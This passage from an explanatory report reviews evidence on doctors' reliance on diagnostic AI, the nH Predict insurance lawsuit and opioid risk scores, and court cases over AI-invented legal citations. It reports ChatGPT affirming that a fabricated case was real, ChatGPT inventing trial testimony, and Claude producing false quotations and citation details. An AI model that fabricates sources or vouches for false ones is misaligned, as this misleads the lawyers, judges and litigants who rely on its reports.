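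If this is right, Xu's study doesn't establish that physicians resist wrong advice, and Qazi's doesn't establish that wrong advice makes physicians do worse than they would alone. A better test would use real AI errors, cases that physicians can usually solve unaided, and a comparison group that gets no advice.

### Explanations for radiologists

LLM explanations misled lay people in Xu's study, but they might help specialists who can check the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation,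 a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

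Only the step-by-step explanations produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. However, asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it gave step-by-step explanations and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups of radiologists. The ranked list put the right diagnosis first in only 13 cases, so the poor results with it may have little to do with the format.

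To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only what accompanies it. Xu's study did this. Its physicians gained most from seeing the program's answer alone (25.8 points) and least from the LLM explanations (17.7 points), though the difference was not statistically significant. The radiology study is therefore a good reason to keep testing step-by-step explanations, but it would be premature for a hospital to rely on them to catch errors.

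### Trials in which AI improves detection

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when AI fails, but a hospital also needs to know how often AI helps. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, brings together the results for all 105,934 women.

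| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a screening trial, AI support helped find about one extra cancer for every 700 women, without raising the rate of false alarms, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are especially important because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was slightly lower with AI support. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial provides good evidence that the rate was not much higher.

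The benefit of the extra detections to patients is less clear. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, yet only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. The next screening might have caught some of the others, and some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they grew too slowly ever to cause harm. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

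MASAI is consistent with the evidence on wrong advice. Sánchez also cites smaller experiments in which people's accuracy at reading images fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Radiologists in MASAI may have made the same kind of mistake, but the trial's totals include any such mistakes along with the cancers that AI helped to find, and the balance clearly favoured AI. That balance is the right basis for a screening programme to decide whether to use the software. The programme can find where to improve further by studying how readers behave when the software fails.

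Software also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that highlights suspicious areas on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer. Some studies of everyday practice have found no benefit.

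### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors seem to get less out of AI when they have to reason through a whole case than when screening software points out something for them to look at. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through vignettes with either conventional resources alone or GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

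Access to a system that outscored the physicians by 16 points barely improved their work. Agarwal and colleagues found under-reliance among radiologists too, who gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. In Xu's study, physicians who were usually wrong kept favoring their own diagnosis over a program's, which was usually right.

The 92% figure probably overstates what patients lost. In a vignette, somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job. GPT-4 might do worse with a confused patient who forgets to mention her medication. A score for written reasoning may also favour an LLM, which can list evidence for and against a diagnosis without getting tired or running out of time.

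But planted errors are only part of the problem. When a system is more accurate than a doctor, following it corrects more of her mistakes than it introduces, so a hospital that teaches her only to be suspicious of AI could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

### Loss of skill

Even if AI makes doctors more accurate today, they may become less able to work without it. The main evidence is a 2025 observational study of experienced endoscopists at several centres, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the doctors began using it routinely on other patients. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

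If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed every adenoma in about 6 more patients out of 100. This would be serious, because colonoscopy prevents cancer by finding and removing adenomas.

But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed. The clinics may have been busier in the second period, or the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been less likely to have adenomas. In a Norwegian study, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, replacing 15 surveillance patients in every 100 with bowel disease patients would lower the detection rate by 6 percentage points, even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. A shift of that size would be hard to miss, but several smaller changes could add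 up to the same effect, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they recorded.

The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), looked for lasting effects. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

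| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, so Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence of learning or deskilling.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń found. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

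Both studies could also be right, because the doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI on other patients, while those in Pedersen's had stopped. An endoscopist who gets used to the software drawing a box around each suspicious area may search the screen less actively when the software is off. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had such software. A habit of waiting for the box may disappear once the doctor works without AI for a while, but a lost ability to recognise a flat, pale adenoma may not return. Even a temporary habit would harm patients at a hospital that has the software in only some of its rooms.

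The concern about trainees is different, because a doctor who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. A before-and-after study can't detect this, since there is no earlier skill to measure. The little evidence available is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with the software later performed better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result. A convincing test would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the software, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

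## How do algorithmic scores outweigh patients and doctors?

A doctor can ignore a diagnostic program she distrusts, but she has less freedom when an insurer or a state uses a score that can affect whether her patient gets the treatment she wants to give. The insurer may stop paying around the day a program predicted the patient could go home, or a warning score may appear beside the patient's name before he describes his pain.

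### From a forecast to a cut-off

Medicare is the US public health insurance program, mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. After a hospital stay, many members need post-acute care, often in a skilled nursing facility that provides daily nursing or therapy. The insurer decides whether to pay for this care and for how long.

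naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages this care with the help of a program called nH Predict. Patients and families suing the insurer describe the program in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They say it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. The insurer's description, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), is that the program estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she may regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

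Such forecasts are useful for planning. A family that expects a patient home in 17 days has time to install a handrail and arrange a nurse. But even an accurate forecast can be a poor basis for limiting coverage. If half of all patients like this one recover within 17 days and half take longer, a plan that stops paying on day 17 will stop too early for about half of them.

According to UnitedHealth Group, nH Predict doesn't set any limit. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. At each review, a coordinator can extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and the insurer says they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

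Even if all this is true and a physician signs every denial, the forecast could still affect who loses coverage, because it influences when a case comes up for review. Suppose each review wrongly ends coverage for 10% of the patients who still need care. A patient who needs care throughout would then have a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage with one review and a 34% chance with four.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs allege that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, and she had 20 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, she could exceed the projections by only four days in total, and a single patient could use all four. Under such a target, a coordinator who thought a forecast was wrong would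 still have a strong reason to follow it.

A target like this would also make the program look accurate. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient can't afford to stay, she leaves that day and the prediction appears correct, whether or not she was ready to go home. Comparing predicted with actual stays therefore can't show how well nH Predict estimates medical need, unless the comparison includes patients whose coverage didn't depend on the forecast.

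### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says that his insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that they then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Their account appears in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the insurance industry. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023.

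The plaintiffs say nH Predict overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. They also say employees refused patients' and doctors' requests for the program's reports because the information was proprietary. If so, a doctor contesting a forecast couldn't find out which facts it had left out. The insurer denies that the program decides coverage, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's claim.

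In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The insurer's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did. The answer doesn't depend on whether any patient needed more care.

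The most informative ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, which requires the insurer to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The insurer must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make post-acute care recommendations. These records could show whether the alleged 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

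However, the court did not require the insurer to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the company wanted from the program without being able to test the program's forecasts. The court also did not decide whether the insurer used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and said the parties could argue that later.

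The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing about whether the insurer could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

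### What the denial rates show

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused requests for post-acute care far more often than requests for other care. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota noted in its March order that the rate had more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

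The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff and nH Predict together in July 2019, so stricter reviewers alone could have caused the increase. The Senate figures also concern prior authorization, in which a patient needs approval before care begins, while Lokken's complaint is about the end of a stay. UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization and that coordinators have not used it in those reviews since May 2023. Coordinators could therefore have used it during the years the Senate staff studied.

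The plaintiffs' most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an estimate that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which they allege "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim first-hand knowledge. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source for that figure covers insurance bought through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

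Even if both numbers were right, we could infer little from them about the denials that nobody appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and any number of the other 9,980 could be wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives better figures. It covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, presents these figures alongside the watchdog's results for two costlier kinds of care. The last column is the product of the two before it.

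| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients appealed 18 of every 100 denials for skilled nursing and won about 17 of those appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of denials were wrong. If all 82 unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 99%. The true rate is probably well inside this range, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, so the lack of an appeal does not mean the patient agreed with the denial.

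A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong, either. KFF notes that if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can harm the plan's public star rating. An insurer may prefer to approve the care itself before that happens, especially if few people appeal. This would make the reversal rate a poor measure of error, but it would also mean that patients who appeal get care that others in the same position don't.

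naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. This is a good reason to distrust naviHealth's refusals. It is weak evidence about nH Predict, because coordinators had stopped using the program for these requests a year earlier, if the insurer's account is correct.

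UnitedHealth also denied many requests in settings where it says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. It turned down 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66% for rehabilitation facilities, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). The patients and services in these settings differ from those where the algorithm is used, so the comparison doesn't rule out that nH Predict increases denials. But an insurer can refuse many requests without it, so banning it might change less than patients hope.

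To find the real error rate, independent doctors would have to examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general plans to review a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

### Opioid risk scores

nH Predict's forecasts concern how long someone needs care, while an opioid risk score can affect whether a doctor believes that a patient is in pain. US states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and many require doctors to check them before prescribing. In many states, doctors see this information through NarxCare, software from the company Bamboo Health.

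NarxCare turns a patient's prescription history into separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, each from 000 to 999. The scores rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the doses, and the overlaps between prescriptions, and recent prescriptions count for more. Another score estimates the risk of a fatal overdose. NarxCare's maker doesn't publish the full formula and tells doctors not to use the scores as the sole reason to give or refuse a drug, but the scores often appear in the patient's electronic record before the doctor and patient talk.

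Maia Szalavitz's 2021 WIRED article *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* describes a woman who went to hospital in severe pain. She had endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows outside the womb. Staff stopped giving her opioids, and her gynaecologist's practice later dropped her, citing a NarxCare report. Vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her dogs, and the database listed them under her name. This probably explains the report, because it made her seem to be collecting drugs from many prescribers.

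A doctor could have cleared this up by asking her about the prescriptions. She knew who had taken the drugs, and the score didn't include that information. Even Grundmann's limited version of preemption lets a person use this kind of knowledge against an authority. But the score had made her look like someone a doctor shouldn't believe.

NarxCare has had little independent validation. In 2021, Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared its narcotic score with the answers that about 1,500 pharmacy customers in Indiana and Ohio gave to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The score was moderately good at separating people at low risk from the rest. The study therefore judged the score against what patients said about themselves. People may be more honest with a researcher than with a doctor who can refuse them a drug, but the study gives little support for trusting the score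 over the patient's own account.

A score can also predict overdoses well and still be a bad reason to refuse treatment. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients will die of an overdose within a year, and a score flags 5,000 patients, including 50 of those 100. A flagged patient is ten times as likely as the average patient to die of an overdose, but 99% of flagged patients will not. That risk is high enough to justify giving all 5,000 naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, but not to justify cutting off their painkillers. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that suddenly stopping opioids in physically dependent patients can cause withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

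### Epistemic injustice

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't understand their experience or explain it to others because the shared concepts they need are missing.

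In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), Giorgia Pozzi argues that doctors treat opioid risk scores as markers of trustworthiness, so a patient with a high score loses credibility without good reason. In *Automated opioid risk scores*, published the same year, she adds that the system can determine what a term such as "high risk" means in a consultation, and no human can contest it. She calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". A patient might explain that she sees five doctors because she has a complicated illness, but the software has already classified five prescribers as a warning sign.

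Doctors discounted patients long before they had algorithmic scores. In a 2016 study, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half of 222 white medical students and trainee doctors believed at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's. A low score might help a patient whose doctor would otherwise suspect her for no reason, so removing the software could make some patients worse off.

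The reply shows that scores should be compared with real doctors rather than ideal ones. It also limits Pozzi's argument, because doubting someone on good evidence isn't an injustice. If a score reliably identified people who were misleading their doctors, some loss of credibility would be fair, but that would require much better validation than NarxCare has. A score can also do more lasting damage than one prejudiced doctor, because a patient can try another doctor, but a misleading prescription record produces the same high score at every clinic that uses NarxCare.

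A hospital could test whether scores reduce prejudice or add to it. It could hide the scores from randomly chosen doctors, who would still see the underlying prescriptions, and compare how doctors with and without the scores treat patients of different races with similar conditions.

### Who has to make the decision

For insurance coverage, US regulators have responded mainly by requiring a clinician to decide. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't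 end post-acute care based on that prediction alone.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may do so. The tools also can't rely solely on group data or replace the professional's decision. The law applies to health plans and insurers that California regulates. It does little for most Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

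Both rules would forbid the practice alleged in the Lokken case, but they allow the one the insurer describes, in which a program helps to schedule reviews and a physician signs the denials. To tell the two practices apart, a regulator would need to check more than the signatures, for example how often physicians extend stays past the predicted date. Neither rule covers a doctor who refuses a painkiller because of a NarxCare score, since a clinician makes that decision.

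Medicare is bringing AI-assisted review into its traditional programme, which has rarely required prior authorization. Its pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and Medicare plans to run it until the end of 2031. Technology companies review requests for a limited list of treatments, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Doctors who skip prior authorization face a review before Medicare pays. In July 2026, KFF described the pilot as a test of AI tools for these reviews.

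Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request under WISeR. However, the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a wrongful refusal can earn them money if nobody challenges it. Reversals on appeal would reveal only some of these mistakes, as they do in Medicare Advantage. Medicare could find the rest by paying independent doctors to check a random sample of refusals.

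## What happens when lawyers and judges rely on AI text?

Lawyers and judges keep citing AI-invented cases in briefs and court orders, even though legal citations are much easier to check than a forecast that leads an insurer to end a patient's care. The patient usually can't see how the program reached that forecast.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. When the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by the citations. A federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that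 sells legal data.

### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material hallucinated by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 1,600 by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By 12 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data that day and counted 885 US decisions about people representing themselves and 587 about lawyers. The decisions about lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

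A running total of cases can hide a slowdown because it never falls. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach researchers late. Charlotin's total jumped from 712 to 979 in about four weeks around January 2026, probably because he was still adding many older decisions.

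The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out errors that no court noticed. It includes warnings as well as punishments, and only 116 of the 587 US decisions about lawyers record a professional sanction.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people file, so the database can't show how often such documents contain errors. The 361 decisions would amount to about one in 280 if US lawyers had filed 100,000 of these documents in 2026, and about one in 14,000 if they had filed 5 million. Part of the increase could also come from judges looking harder for errors.

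People representing themselves account for 59% of the US decisions in the database. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that people outside prison who represented themselves brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, up from about 11% between 2005 and 2022. So people representing themselves seem more likely than lawyers to get caught with invented material, although the comparison is imperfect because the database also covers state courts, criminal cases and prisoners.

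The recorded errors probably aren't typical of all errors either, because invented cases are the easiest to notice. In an analysis of 3,609 recorded errors described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If courts caught 90% of invented cases but only 30% of misdescriptions, these figures would mean that misdescriptions were about one and a half times as common as invented cases.

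### Why lawyers don't check

A lawyer can confirm in two minutes that a case exists, so checking a brief with 30 citations takes an hour. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument might take another 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in total. If she used AI to write the brief in an afternoon, a proper check could use up most of the time she saved.

Some errors take even longer to check for. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over his brief in a murder appeal. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial, and that the brief contained false testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Searching a case database wouldn't have exposed the false testimony. He would have had to compare the summary with the trial record, the work he had used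 ChatGPT to avoid. He told Reuters that he hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts.

Other lawyers know about the risk and ask the AI to check its own work. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 after finding seven invented or misrepresented quotations. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer had used Claude to write the brief, and a law clerk had already caught other false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Mata's lawyer had made much the same mistake three years earlier. A second answer from the same system is a poor check because whatever caused the first error can cause it again.

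Adding more people doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which both sides cited cases that didn't exist, and the judge cancelled the trial. Lawyers had co-signed the filings without reading them. Each person who signs a brief may assume that somebody else has read it, which fits Skitka's suggestion that people work less hard in a group. Courts also count on each side to find the other's mistakes, and that safeguard is weaker when both sides have stopped reading.

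Knowing about AI hallucinations doesn't always stop lawyers from filing them. An Illinois firm whose lawyers had published warnings about AI still filed an invented citation. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical. A lawyer defending Anthropic, which makes Claude, admitted that her team had filed a citation that Claude had given a false title and false authors.

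Lawyers can also come to believe that checking is unnecessary when nobody questions a brief they didn't check. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma sanctioned one side's lawyers, who had filed eleven documents containing fabricated citations and other errors. He wrote that the filings "were trusted, but never verified", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025). The lawyers had to pay $6,000 in sanctions and more than $23,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

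Most penalties are smaller. Among the US decisions that ordered a lawyer to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Suppose skipping a proper check saves a lawyer eight hours worth $300 each, or $2,400, and carries a 1 in 50 chance of a $3,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $60, so the fine alone gives her little reason to check, though she also risks her reputation and her client's case. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for checking, so the temptation to skip it is probably greatest for those who work for a fixed fee.

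### Do specialised legal tools solve the problem?

Companies that sell legal research software have tried to prevent hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of real legal documents and passes the results to an LLM, which uses them to write an answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

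Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that didn't support it, so those percentages don't mean that up to a third of the answers cited fake cases. A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed many of these errors. The team ran the tests in 2024, and vendors have changed their products since.

A newer test gives a better impression of AI, though not of specialised tools in particular. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave legal research questions to ChatGPT and to human lawyers. ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. A lawyer who copied ChatGPT's answers would have done better on this test than the average lawyer did alone, so under-reliance can be a mistake in law as well as in medicine. But that lawyer would still have lost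 20% of the marks, and an opponent could exploit those mistakes. The score also can't be compared with Magesh's percentages to measure progress, because the questions and scoring were different.

Court decisions confirm that specialised tools still fail. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool. Charlotin tracked vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

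It is hard to establish from Charlotin's database whether specialised tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, although The Straits Times reported that his data suggest they are. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US decisions about lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could appear more often because more lawyers use it. In the Texas survey, about twice as many AI users named ChatGPT as named Westlaw/CoCounsel, so a ratio of nearly two to one in the database is not evidence that legal products are safer.

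### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

Invented material can also get into a judge's own order. In June 2025, a group of teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged a Mississippi law that, among other things, stops public schools and universities from requiring diversity training. On 20 July, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing the law until the court could hear more argument.

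*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. Grassley (2025), a US senator who wrote to the judge about the order, said it also misquoted the law and referred to declarations (written statements of evidence) by four people who appeared nowhere in the case. The order also claimed that the law had already ended certain college programmes, which apparently never existed.

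The state's lawyers raised the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The replacement carried the original date, and the first version disappeared from the public docket. The news site Mississippi Today discovered that the replacement also cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that doesn't exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) relayed this discovery before the end of July.

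In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction (a longer-lasting order) that incorporated the replacement order and its fake case. The appeals court wrote that the fake citation came to light at oral argument, on 31 August 2026. By then, readers of the news coverage could have known about it for 13 months.

Wingate explained the first order in an October 2025 letter, which Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information about the case. Drafts normally went through several reviews, but somebody had posted an early draft by mistake. Wingate now required a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to attach printouts of all cited cases.

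If this account is right, the first order is a poor example of a judge believing an AI system over his own judgement, because it went out without the reviews that might have caught the errors. The replacement order is harder to explain. His chambers prepared it knowing that the first order contained false material, so they had good reason to check each citation, but it still cited the fake case.

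On 22 October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over the case. Wingate had called the errors "clerical" and said they did not affect his core reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). He may well have intended to block the law whatever the draft said. But the appeals court objected that he had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. It expected him to have "substantial difficulty" setting aside his earlier views, as quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026).

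The court also held that Wingate had got the law wrong, so the injunction would probably have been overturned even without the AI errors. The third judge on the panel, Haynes, joined only the opinion's last paragraph, which overturned the injunction and reassigned the case, though commentators have treated the opinion as a unanimous rebuke. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan account, reprints Haynes's words.

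Wingate's orders had kept the state from enforcing at least part of the law for about 15 months. Even after the ruling, the state had to wait to enforce it until the plaintiffs' deadline to seek a rehearing passed, according to their lawyer in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

### Why an error in an order does more harm

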